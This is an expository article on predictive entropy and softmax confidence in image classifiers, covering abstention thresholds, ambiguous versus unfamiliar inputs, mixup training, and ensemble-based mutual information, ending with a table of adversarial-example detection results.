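# Semantic uncertainty and predictive entropy for inputs that fall between learned classes

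## What is predictive entropy, and when does an input lie between classes?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph to a breed of dog, a tumour to "benign" or "malignant", or an image of a digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn the classes from labelled examples. An ordinary classifier labels every input it receives, including one whose content has moved from one class towards another and one that belongs to no class on the list.

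A handwritten 9 rotated slowly through 180 degrees starts as a clear 9 and ends as a clear 6, with no particular angle at which it stops being one and becomes the other. *Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a trained network on such a rotated image and observed that the image looks like a distorted 5 at 90 degrees. A digit classifier labels the image at every angle, but its user would like a warning at the angles where a person would hesitate. Practitioners usually use predictive entropy for this warning, a number computed from the classifier's own output.

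### Softmax and entropy

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score per class. The scores can be any real numbers, and a larger score favours its class. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same result. The probabilities sum to one for any input, so a network with ten outputs divides all of its probability among the ten digits even when the image shows a teapot. The formula doesn't guarantee that a class with probability 0.9 turns out to be right nine times in ten.

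Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities for one input:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With base-2 logarithms, H is measured in bits. A class with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. If one class has all the probability, H is 0 bits. If two classes have 0.5 each, each contributes 0.5 × 1 and H is 1 bit. If ten classes have 0.1 each, H is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten classes. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists the properties that make entropy attractive as a measure of uncertainty: it is never negative, it is largest for the uniform distribution, and it stays the same when classes swap places. Because of that last property, a tie between 6 and 9 has the same entropy as a tie between 0 and 1, so entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread but not which classes share it.

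| Probabilities over the ten digits | Largest probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All on 9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on 9, 0.1 on 6 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 on 9, 0.5 on 6 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 on 9, the rest spread evenly over the other nine | 0.6 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 on each digit | 0.1 | 3.32 |

An even split between 6 and 9 is roughly what we would hope to see around the middle of the rotation, yet its entropy is less than a third of the maximum. The image with probability 0.6 on a single digit has more than twice as much entropy, although its top label is more likely to be right. This matters when choosing a threshold.

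### Abstaining by threshold

Abstention, which much of the literature calls rejection, means that the classifier gives no label and passes the input on, typically to a person. In the simplest arrangement, the classifier computes a rejection score for each input and abstains when the score is above a threshold. Predictive entropy can serve as the score, as can one minus the largest class probability.

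Papers differ on whether a higher score favors answering or abstaining. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) have the classifier abstain when a confidence score falls below a threshold. Liu and colleagues also abstain below the threshold, even though they call their score an uncertainty score. From here on, a higher score always means more reason to abstain.

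The threshold fixes the coverage, which is the share of inputs that get a label. Suppose a digit classifier makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 test images, an error of 3%, and its owner sets the threshold so that it abstains on the 100 images with the highest scores, reducing coverage to 90%. If 21 of the mistakes were among those 100 images, nine remain among the 900 labelled ones, and the error on labelled images is 1%. If the 30 mistakes had received the 30 highest scores, this error would have reached zero at 97% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall in accuracy from this perfect ranking the selective-classification gap. The gap depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot find that the common ways of recalibrating a network's confidence after training do little to close the gap.

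Coverage and covered error have to be read together, because a classifier can achieve a very low error by labelling almost nothing. Both figures also depend on the test set. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, assume that the test data contain examples of the kind of rejection being studied. But a standard collection of upright digits contains few images halfway between 6 and 9, and a 9 rotated by 90 degrees arguably has no correct label to count an error against. A good error–coverage curve is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier handles such images.

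### What an error costs

Chow (1957), writing about machines that read characters from documents such as cheques, treated recognition as a statistical decision problem in which each outcome has a penalty and the system should minimise the expected total. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label and c for abstaining. If the most likely class has probability p, giving that label has an expected penalty of 1 − p, while abstaining always has a penalty of c. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when p is below 1 − c. At exactly 1 − c, the two options have the same expected penalty. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, illustrate the rule with c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8.

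Suppose a misread digit on a cheque costs £10 to put right and a clerk's glance costs £2, so c is again 0.2. If an image has a top probability of 0.7, labelling it loses £3 on average, which is more than the cost of the glance, so the machine should abstain. If the top probability is 0.9, labelling loses only £1 on average, so the machine should label the image.

Whether a classifier should abstain on an ambiguous image depends partly on c, the penalty for abstaining. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep c below 0.5, as most of this literature does. An input split evenly between two classes has a top probability of 0.5. Any c below 0.5 puts the threshold above that, so the classifier abstains. If c were 0.6, the threshold would fall to 0.4, and the classifier would minimize its expected penalty by guessing between 6 and 9.

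It is often unclear how much loss to assign to an abstention. An alternative is to fix the highest tolerable error and maximise coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimise the error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as assigning a loss to abstention: give the label with the lowest expected loss, and abstain when that loss is above a threshold. Inputs exactly at the threshold may need a random choice. The paper also defines a proper uncertainty score as one that ranks inputs by expected loss.

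When all errors are equally bad and the probabilities are correct, one minus the largest probability passes this test by construction. Entropy passes with two classes, because it rises as their probabilities get closer, but it fails with ten. If c is 0.45, Chow's rule labels an image only when its top probability is at least 0.55. It labels the image with 0.6 on one digit, whose entropy is 2.24 bits, and abstains on the even split between 6 and 9, whose entropy is 1 bit. No entropy threshold can do the same, because any threshold that accepts 2.24 bits also accepts 1 bit. Entropy is therefore worse than the largest probability at flagging a pure two-way ambiguity, even when the probabilities are correct.

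Chow's rule is optimal for the true class probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for the different classes. Separate thresholds can't make up for every bad estimate. If a network assigns a probability of 0.98 to some digit for the sideways 9, the entropy is close to zero, and Chow's rule accepts the label unless the penalty for abstaining is less than a fiftieth of the penalty for an error.

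### Ambiguity and outliers

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of classifiers that can decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons to abstain, using the example of a dog-breed classifier. A dog with the size of a retriever and the coat colour of a Labrador has features of two classes, so too many answers look likely. Declining to classify it is ambiguity abstention, the case discussed so far. A photograph of a cat is unlike anything in the training data, and none of the classifier's classes is correct. Declining to classify it is outlier abstention, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. An unusual photograph of a dog can also be an outlier, and Schuster gives the example of a dog in the snow shown to a system trained on summer pictures.

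One can find an outlier using only the positions of the training examples, since a point far from all of them is far away whatever their labels. Finding an ambiguous point also requires the labels, to check whether examples of different classes mix in the region around it.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose output distinguishes ambiguous inputs from novel ones. It uses conformal prediction, which tries each possible label on the new input and keeps every label that would not make the input too strange compared with past examples. With two classes, the resulting set can contain one label, both or neither. Both labels mean the input is ambiguous, and an empty set means it is novel. Softmax has no equivalent of the empty set because its probabilities must sum to one.

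Here, an in-between input is one whose content lies between two or more learned classes, so that a person would call it ambiguous or a blend. An anomalous, or "out-of-distribution", input is unlike the training data and belongs to none of the classes. An input can be both ambiguous and unlike the training data, and each is a reason to abstain. For example, a person may find the sideways 9 ambiguous, and it is also somewhat unlike the upright digits the network was trained on.

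### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature discusses this subject using two terms from statistics. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input itself is compatible with several labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Schuster reports an argument by Hüllermeier and Waegeman that uncertainty is aleatoric for ambiguous inputs and epistemic for outliers, because ambiguity comes from overlap between the classes, while an outlier lies where training data are missing.

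This match is a sound first approximation, but it is inexact for ambiguity. Hendrickx and colleagues count as ambiguity the case in which the designer has chosen too simple a model, such as a straight boundary between classes where the true boundary is curved. More data will not help there, but the fault lies in the model rather than the input, and Wimmer and colleagues list this kind of misfit as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is not fixed either. The appendix to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. With the rotated digit, for example, a 6 and an upside-down 9 are no longer hard to tell apart if the data also records which way up the page was.

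More photographs of dogs will never give a dog-breed classifier the right breed for an outlier such as a cat. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves a related point by constructing a case with one bit of uncertainty, as much as in the toss of a fair coin. No amount of data from the distribution in use can reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it. Such uncertainty is not aleatoric, and it is not epistemic either if "epistemic" means reducible with more training data.

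Researchers disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is large. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two models that give opposite predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but small if it depends on how many plausible models remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the competing definitions conflate several distinct quantities, and that it is misleading to claim that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase for inputs outside the training data. The two terms are still useful for describing where a doubt comes from, but they do not reliably indicate what a particular score measures.

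### Semantic uncertainty and drift

Semantic uncertainty here means doubt about which learned class an input belongs to, or whether it belongs to any. It covers both the sideways digit and the cat shown to a classifier trained on dogs. In work on language models, the phrase means doubt about the meaning of an answer, which "semantic entropy" is meant to measure. Predictive entropy is a property of a network's output, whereas semantic uncertainty concerns how the input relates to the classes, and either can be high while the other is low.

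The rotation is also easy to confuse with concept drift, which is a change over time in the relation between inputs and labels. As the 9 turns, the input changes, but what counts as a 6 or a 9 stays the same. Time plays no real part, since the images could arrive in any order. Concept drift is the standard worry in malware detection, because a family of malicious programs evolves after engineers have trained the detector, and the examples that defined the family no longer describe it.

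Inputs that fall between classes and inputs affected by concept drift can look alike to a classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues mention drift as one source of novel inputs, and an evolved program may well land between two old classes or far from all of them. But a classifier that abstains on a sideways 9 is still as good as it was before, whereas under concept drift the classes themselves are out of date. A familiar-looking program may now deserve a different label, and neither its entropy nor its distance from the old training data will necessarily reveal the change.

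## Why can a classifier be confident about an input halfway between two classes?

As an image of a 9 rotates into a 6, a network's probabilities change smoothly, but nearly all of the change can happen within a few degrees. Outside that range the entropy is close to zero, possibly including at angles where a person would hesitate.

### The width of the uncertain zone

Take two classes, A and B, and let d be the raw score for A minus the raw score for B. (The literature calls raw scores "logits".) With two classes, softmax reduces to

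p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The larger of the two probabilities is below 0.9 only when d is between −ln 9 and ln 9, or about −2.2 and 2.2.

Suppose that d falls steadily from +M at a clear A to −M at a clear B. The uncertain zone covers 4.4 of this 2M range, so it takes up 2.2/M of the path. For M = 10 this is 22%, and for M = 30 it is 7%. If the scores for a rotating 9 changed this way with M = 30, the larger probability would be below 0.9 for about 13 of the 180 degrees.

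| M | Share of the path with the larger probability below 0.9 | Entropy one tenth of the path away from the tie (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.53 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.025 |

The last column matters because the network's boundary may not be where a person would put the midpoint. If the boundary and the person's midpoint are a tenth of the path apart and M is 30, the network assigns one class a probability of 0.998 at the person's midpoint.

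The uncertain zone can't disappear completely. The probabilities change continuously along the path, so two classes must tie for the highest probability where the top label changes. Neither can have a probability above one half there, so the entropy is at least 1 bit. But a test of only a handful of images along the path can easily miss this point.

### Why training makes the scores larger

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. The labels are usually "hard", meaning they put all the probability on one class, so the loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to that class. With two classes, A and B, the loss for an example of class A is ln(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the network's logit for A minus its logit for B. This loss is about 0.1 at d = 2.2 and 0.00005 at d = 10, and it never reaches zero.

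Once a network labels every training example correctly, doubling the weights and offsets of its last layer doubles every score difference and lowers the loss on every example. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite score difference. In practice, the differences stay finite because training stops or because the designer penalises large weights (a form of regularisation).

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, worked out which arrangement of the last layer minimises a regularised cross-entropy loss when the classes are equally common. In this arrangement, each class forms a tight cluster, and the clusters point in directions as far from one another as possible. They measured the last-layer weights of trained networks, from small digit classifiers to one with 1,000 classes, and found that the weights matched this arrangement reasonably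 well, although related classes such as dog breeds were somewhat closer together.

A steep transition between two classes is a sensible way to separate clear examples. When the training set contains only clear digits with hard labels, making the transition steeper would not raise the loss on any training image. The classifier's predictions for inputs halfway between the classes are therefore a by-product of fitting clear examples of each class.

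### Abrupt switches between categories

People show a similar effect, called categorical perception. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues played listeners synthetic syllables that moved in even steps from "ba" to "da". Listeners distinguished a "ba" from a "da" better than two versions of "ba" that were physically just as far apart. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists the effect's three standard signs: people's labels switch sharply at the boundary, people tell stimuli apart there better than the labels alone would predict, and two stimuli on opposite sides of the boundary seem further apart than two equally spaced stimuli on the same side.

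Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, argue that learning to classify produces this effect by itself. Well inside a class, a small change in the input leaves the right answer unchanged, so a precise record of the input is of little use. Near a boundary, the same small change can alter the answer. They express this as a coding cost, which is half the average of

categorisation uncertainty / neural sensitivity

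over all inputs. The numerator measures how quickly the class probabilities change as the input changes, and the denominator how quickly the network's internal activity changes. To keep the cost low, the activity has to be most sensitive near the boundaries.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of a 4 and a 9 would only superimpose the two, so they trained a separate network to compress and reconstruct digits, then interpolated between the compressed versions to get a series of plausible digits that turn from a 4 into a 9. They fed the series to a small network with two hidden layers and measured the distance between its internal activity for each image and the next. This distance was roughly constant along the series before training, but had a clear peak at the decision boundary afterward. In a network with three hidden layers, the peak, averaged over many pairs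 of digits, was higher in deeper layers.

A larger network, trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, behaved the same way on morphed animals. Its early layers responded to visual details, such as a tongue hanging out of a mouth, but its last hidden layer distinguished neighbouring images only where they fell on opposite sides of the boundary between cat and dog.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured distances between internal representations, not the width of the high-entropy zone. The stretching is still relevant to the calculation above. If the scores change fastest near the boundary, the uncertain zone is narrower for a given M than it would be with the steady fall.

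Later work has studied this question in other kinds of model. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* looks for warping at the points where numbers gain a digit. It considers whether learning the categories warps the representation or the format of the input already imposes the categories. For the morphed 4 and 9, the curve was flat before training, which favours the explanation based on learning.

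### What people see in a blend

A classifier's sudden switch from one class to another is a fault only if people would hesitate at the same point, and on blended images they often don't. In *Perceptual Dominance in Brief Presentations of Mixed Images*, Gruber, Haruvi and colleagues (2018) averaged the pixels of pairs of photographs and showed people each blend for a tenth of a second. People reported only one of the two objects in 70.5% of trials, both in 6%, and nothing recognisable in 23.2%.

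The researchers gave similar blends to VGG19, a standard image network with 1,000 classes. They counted an original image as recognised if any of its five most likely classes was also among the five most likely for the blend. By this measure, the network recognised only one image in 76.5% of cases, both in 17.4% and neither in 6%. When they compared the top two classes instead, it recognised neither in 21.4% of cases, close to the human figure. So this experiment doesn't clearly show whether people fail to recognise either image more often than the network does. The overlap also doesn't measure the network's confidence, because it could be the same whether the network gave one image's class a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

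In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) blended pairs of small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as ship, cat and truck. They told 81 participants which two classes each blend contained, and asked them to estimate the proportions and their confidence in the estimate. The median estimates followed a rough S-shape: they were close to half and half for an even blend, but changed faster than the true proportions around the middle. Average confidence fell from 0.79 when one image made up 90% of the blend to 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 at 50%.

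These averages cover images that people judged very differently. People put the bird's share at 99% on average for one even blend of a bird and a cat, and the car's share at 87% for one of a car and a bird. An even blend of pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether an image is ambiguous, and a network that is confident about one is not always wrong. The original photographs are also so small that some are hard to recognise before blending.

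Networks don't necessarily find the same images difficult as people do. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compared ten networks with people on ordinary recognition, not on blends. At every presentation time, people's behaviour matched other people's more closely than the networks' behaviour did. An input that people would place between two classes can therefore fall well to one side of a network's boundary.

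### A third class in the middle

With more than two classes, the entropy can be low even where A and B tie. Suppose a clear example of A scores 15 for A, −15 for B and 8 for a third class, C. Along the path to a clear example of B, A's score falls steadily to −15, B's rises steadily to 15 and C's stays at 8. At the start, A has a probability of 0.999. Halfway, A and B both score 0, so C has a probability of 0.999 and the entropy is less than 0.01 bits.

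The difference between A and B still falls from +30 to −30, as it does when M = 30, but their tie at the midpoint no longer matters because C scores higher than both. The top label changes from A to C about 23% of the way along, and from C to B at about 77%. Entropy rises around these two points but is close to zero in the middle, where the user most wants a warning.

In the evenly spaced arrangement that Pearce and colleagues describe, a straight line between the centres of clusters A and B would not enter a third class, because halfway along it the scores for A and B tie above all the others. But an image that changes steadily may not follow a straight line through the network's internal features. For example, a sideways 9 can contain strokes that resemble a 5, and a network that has learned to recognise those strokes will respond to them.

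People sometimes see a third class in a blend too. In a pilot with eight participants, Collins and colleagues let people spread their probability over all ten classes, and some of it went to classes that were in neither original. This small study of people doesn't show how often a network's path crosses a third class. When it does, the blend is hard to detect from the output. If the halfway image has the same last-layer features as a genuine 5, both will have the same entropy and the same value for any other score computed from those features.

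### Confidence far from the training data

An in-between input may also be unlike anything in the training set, in which case the network has to extrapolate. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, for a large family of networks built from ReLU units, confidence stays at a fixed level in regions outside the training data. ReLU units replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged.

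Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. In any one region, some units are switched off and the rest are linear, so the raw scores are a linear function of the input x:

f(x) = Vx + a

Each entry of the matrix V is the slope of one class's score with respect to one feature of the input.

If a single feature increases without limit while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters a region and stays there. There are only finitely many regions, and the input can't return to one it has left because the regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

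Inside the last region, every score changes at a constant rate. If none of the slopes is zero, every score goes to plus or minus infinity, and the probabilities settle at fixed values. If the slopes for that feature also differ between classes, the class with the largest slope ends up with all the probability. For example, if two classes have slopes of 0.5 and 0.3, the gap between their scores grows by 10 for every 50 units of the feature, and a gap of 10 gives the first class a probability of 0.99995 relative to the second. The result about the largest slope adapts work by Hein and colleagues (2019), who scaled the whole input rather than one feature.

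Ulmer and Cinà extend the argument to methods that combine several networks. If each network meets the same condition, predictive entropy and mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, both converge to fixed values as an input moves further away. These values need not be low, since the networks can settle on different classes, but an input a thousand times further away gets no higher uncertainty score.

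The theorem applies only to features with real values that can grow without limit, which excludes categories, and it holds only in that limit. The slopes in the last region must also be nonzero, a condition that fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature's axis. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's plots of a two-dimensional toy problem, about 6.3% of the points lay in a region with at least one zero slope. On the same problem, an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse had much less of the constant uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the proof extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that was already popular in large language models.

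An image classifier rarely meets the theorem's conditions exactly, because pixel values have a maximum. Pearce and colleagues argue that this makes the low-dimensional picture misleading. In two dimensions, the easiest way to make an outlier is to magnify a training example, and magnifying the input of a ReLU network magnifies its scores. But a digit with brighter pixels is still a digit. An unfamiliar image usually differs in its content, and their account of what happens then starts from the raw score for class i:

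score = ‖wᵢ‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θᵢ

Here z is the list of last-layer features for the input, ‖z‖ is its length, wᵢ is the list of weights for class i, and θᵢ is the angle between z and wᵢ. The features of a trained network respond to whatever distinguishes its classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain little of this, so z is either short or an unusual combination of features that aligns with no class. Either one lowers the confidence when the classes are evenly spaced.

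A small network was trained on pictures of three digits and then shown pictures of clothing. For six example pictures of digits, the length of z was between 8 and 10, and the top probability rounded to 1. For four pictures of clothing, the length was between 1.3 and 3.9, and the top probabilities were 0.994, 0.681, 0.559 and 0.611. So confidence usually fell, but not for every picture. A network trained on clothing gave two of four pictures of digits a top probability of at least 0.998.

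Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the even spacing matters by freezing the last layer in different arrangements before training the rest of the network on the three digits. Accuracy was at least 99.2% with every arrangement. They measured the detection of clothing by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one (guessing gives 50%). The evenly spaced arrangement reached 98.9%, while three uneven ones scored between 69.5% and 73.6%. High accuracy on familiar digits therefore did not show how the network would treat unfamiliar images.

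In a larger test, they trained a network on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4%. Of the 11.6 points missing from a perfect score, they attributed 4.2 to softmax, either because unfamiliar inputs fell in regions of high confidence or because ambiguous training images had low confidence. They attributed the other 7.4 to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same last-layer features. This split assumes that their estimate of where the training features lie is accurate. When they adapted a network already trained on a large general collection to five other tasks, entropy reached an AUROC of 99.5% and almost all of the overlap disappeared.

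These results suggest that extrapolation doesn't cause most confident mistakes on images, but the unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections, and Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar images. A picture halfway between a 6 and a 9 contains many of the strokes that the network has learned to detect. Confidence will fall if the network detects them only weakly, because z will be short, but there is no reason for it to fall if the network strongly detects one digit's strokes.

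### Training on blends

If hard labels and the absence of in-between examples make the transition steep, an obvious remedy is to train on in-between examples with graded labels. Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by blending pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion λ:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". With such a label, cross-entropy no longer keeps falling as the score difference grows. It is lowest when the cat score exceeds the dog score by ln(λ / (1 − λ)), where λ is the fraction of cat in the blend. This difference is 0 for an even blend and 2.2 for a 90:10 blend. A network that fitted these labels perfectly would have a top probability below 0.9 along 80% of the path between a cat image and a dog image, compared with 7% if the score difference fell steadily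 from M = 30 to −30.

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, drew 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, and made 20 evenly spaced blends of each pair. The network had low entropy wherever the blend lay between the two originals. The calculation would lead us to expect this, because a zone that covers 7% of the path would contain only one or two of the 20 blends. A network trained with mixup had higher entropy at almost all proportions, including when the blend was almost entirely one image.

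Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, weighted by λ. The setting that gives the best accuracy usually produces values of λ close to 0 or 1, so most training images are originals with a little of another image mixed in. The network is almost never trained on a clean image with a hard label, so it learns to give some probability to other classes on every input. This makes familiar inputs harder to separate from unfamiliar ones. Thulasidasan and colleagues had suggested that mixup gives reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar data, but Pinto and colleagues found that it detected such data less well than ordinary training.

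RegMixup adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to the loss on the blend. With the clean-image loss constraining predictions on the originals, the best values for the mixing weight λ moved close to 0.5. Predictive entropy was then very low near the originals and high between them, which is much closer to what a user would want in the rotating digit example.

| Training method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
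|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 88.61% | 96.00% | 86.44% |
| Mixup | 97.01% | 83.17% | 87.53% | 84.02% |
| RegMixup | 97.46% | 89.63% | 96.72% | 90.19% |

On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a difficult set of unfamiliar images, the differences nearly vanished: 55.97% for ordinary training, 55.54% for mixup and 57.05% for RegMixup, all not far above guessing. High entropy on blended images also doesn't guarantee high entropy on the rotating 9. The blends that produced high entropy were overlays of two photographs, the kind of image RegMixup trains on, while a sideways 9 is a single clean shape.

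Mixup's labels are also questionable, because people's estimates of the proportions in a blended image don't change linearly with the actual mix, as mixup assumes. Collins and colleagues trained networks on 7,000 ordinary images and 2,070 blends, then used cross-entropy (lower is better) to compare the networks' probabilities with the spread of human labels on other images. Cross-entropy was 1.65 with mixup's labels for the blends and 1.78 with people's average estimates of the proportions. It fell to 1.48 when the labels based on those estimates were also made softer wherever people had reported low confidence. In a further test, they applied curves fitted to people's estimates throughout full mixup training but left out the confidence, and cross-entropy was 1.16, against 1.15 for ordinary mixup.

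## When entropy is high, does it say whether the input is ambiguous or unfamiliar?

Predictive entropy often rises between classes. It has to reach at least 1 bit where the top label changes, and in some networks it stays high along much of the path between two digits. But a user can't tell from a high value alone what to do next, because an ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one can both produce an even split between 6 and 9, with an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If a digit on a cheque could be a 6 or a 9, a clerk can turn the cheque the right way up and read it. If the image shows a character from an alphabet that wasn't in the training data, neither label is right, and the network's owner may need new training data or a new class.

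High entropy in a single network's class probabilities doesn't show whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, because both kinds of input can produce the same probabilities. The usual remedy is to compare several networks trained on the same data. If an input resembles the training data, the networks should give it similar probabilities, even when those probabilities are split between two classes. If it doesn't, the training data don't determine the networks' outputs for it, so their probabilities may differ.

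### Splitting the entropy

Suppose N networks give an input the probabilities p₁ to p_N, and p̄ is the average of these. The predictive entropy of the whole ensemble is H(p̄). To measure disagreement, compare each member with the average:

I = (1/N) Σₙ Σₖ pₙₖ log₂(pₙₖ / p̄ₖ)

Here pₙₖ is the probability that member n gives to class k. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one member from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the member matches the average exactly. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms gives

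I = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ)

Predictive entropy is the average entropy of the ensemble members plus the mutual information, I. Three ensembles, each with two members and two classes, show how the same total can have different parts.

| First member | Second member | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
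| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Mutual information also measures how much the true label would reveal about which member to believe. In the second ensemble, the label would show which member is right, which is one bit of information. In the first, it would reveal nothing about this, because both members made the same prediction. Most of the literature therefore treats the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

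The members can come from several methods. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network but randomly switches off some of its units on each pass, so repeated passes give different outputs. A Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of one trained network and draws new weights from it. All three roughly approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution over weights that are plausible given the training data. With a single fixed network, there is no disagreement between members, so the mutual information is always zero.

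### Two ways to blend digits

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, tested the split on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They blended pairs of digits in two ways. First, they averaged the pixels. Second, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its position in "latent space", and reconstructs an image from that list. They blended the lists for two digits and reconstructed the results, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did with the 4 and the 9. These reconstructed blends still look like digits, although those near the midpoint may be hard to name.

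Entropy was high along both paths wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent path but peaked clearly in the middle of the pixel path. This is the intended behavior, because both halfway images are ambiguous. The one on the latent path still resembles digits in the training set, but the one on the pixel path doesn't look like a digit anyone would write.

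Smith and Gal then took 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes and compared the halfway images. Pixel blends and autoencoder blends had very different distributions of mutual information, but entropy could not distinguish them. The comparison assumes that the autoencoder stays close to realistic digits, which Smith and Gal thought it did reasonably well. It also depends on the training data. A network trained with mixup, for example, has been trained on thousands of pixel blends, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it.

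These results seem to conflict with those of Pinto and colleagues, whose ordinary network had low entropy on most blends of CIFAR-10 photographs, but the two studies used different data and networks. Smith and Gal also averaged predictions over many dropout passes, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the average entropy of the individual passes. Where the passes disagree, averaging alone widens the high-entropy zone.

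### Confident nonsense

Smith and Gal used a latent space with only two dimensions, so they could reconstruct an image at every point and map the network's uncertainty. Along the borders between clusters of training digits, entropy was high and mutual information was low, as expected. But the same was true in some large regions far from any training data, so the split would wrongly label these unfamiliar images as ambiguous.

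The map also had "holes", where the network was very confident about images that were essentially nonsense, including one it classified as a 2. Smith and Gal attributed the holes to dropout, which explores only small variations on one trained network. Other sets of weights might fit the training digits equally well but respond differently to the nonsense. Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starting weights removed some of the holes, though such an ensemble isn't guaranteed to cover all the plausible weights.

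Mutual information equals predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the ensemble's members. That average is never negative, so at the same threshold, mutual information can't flag an unfamiliar input that predictive entropy misses. If the ensemble's average prediction for the sideways 9 is 0.98 for one digit and 0.02 for another, its predictive entropy is 0.14 bits and its mutual information can be no higher. When all the members assign high probability to the same wrong label, both scores are close to zero.

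### Attacked photographs

Detection depends on how a score ranks inputs, so the bound doesn't make entropy the better detector. Smith and Gal tested detection on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them with high confidence. They took a network pretrained on a large general image collection, gave it a new last layer with dropout, and trained it to tell cats from dogs. They then tried to separate attacked photographs from ordinary test photographs and from photographs with random noise, using 20 dropout passes per image. The table gives the AUROC for three attacks at the weaker of two strengths.

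| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| Fast gradient method | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Momentum iterative method | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

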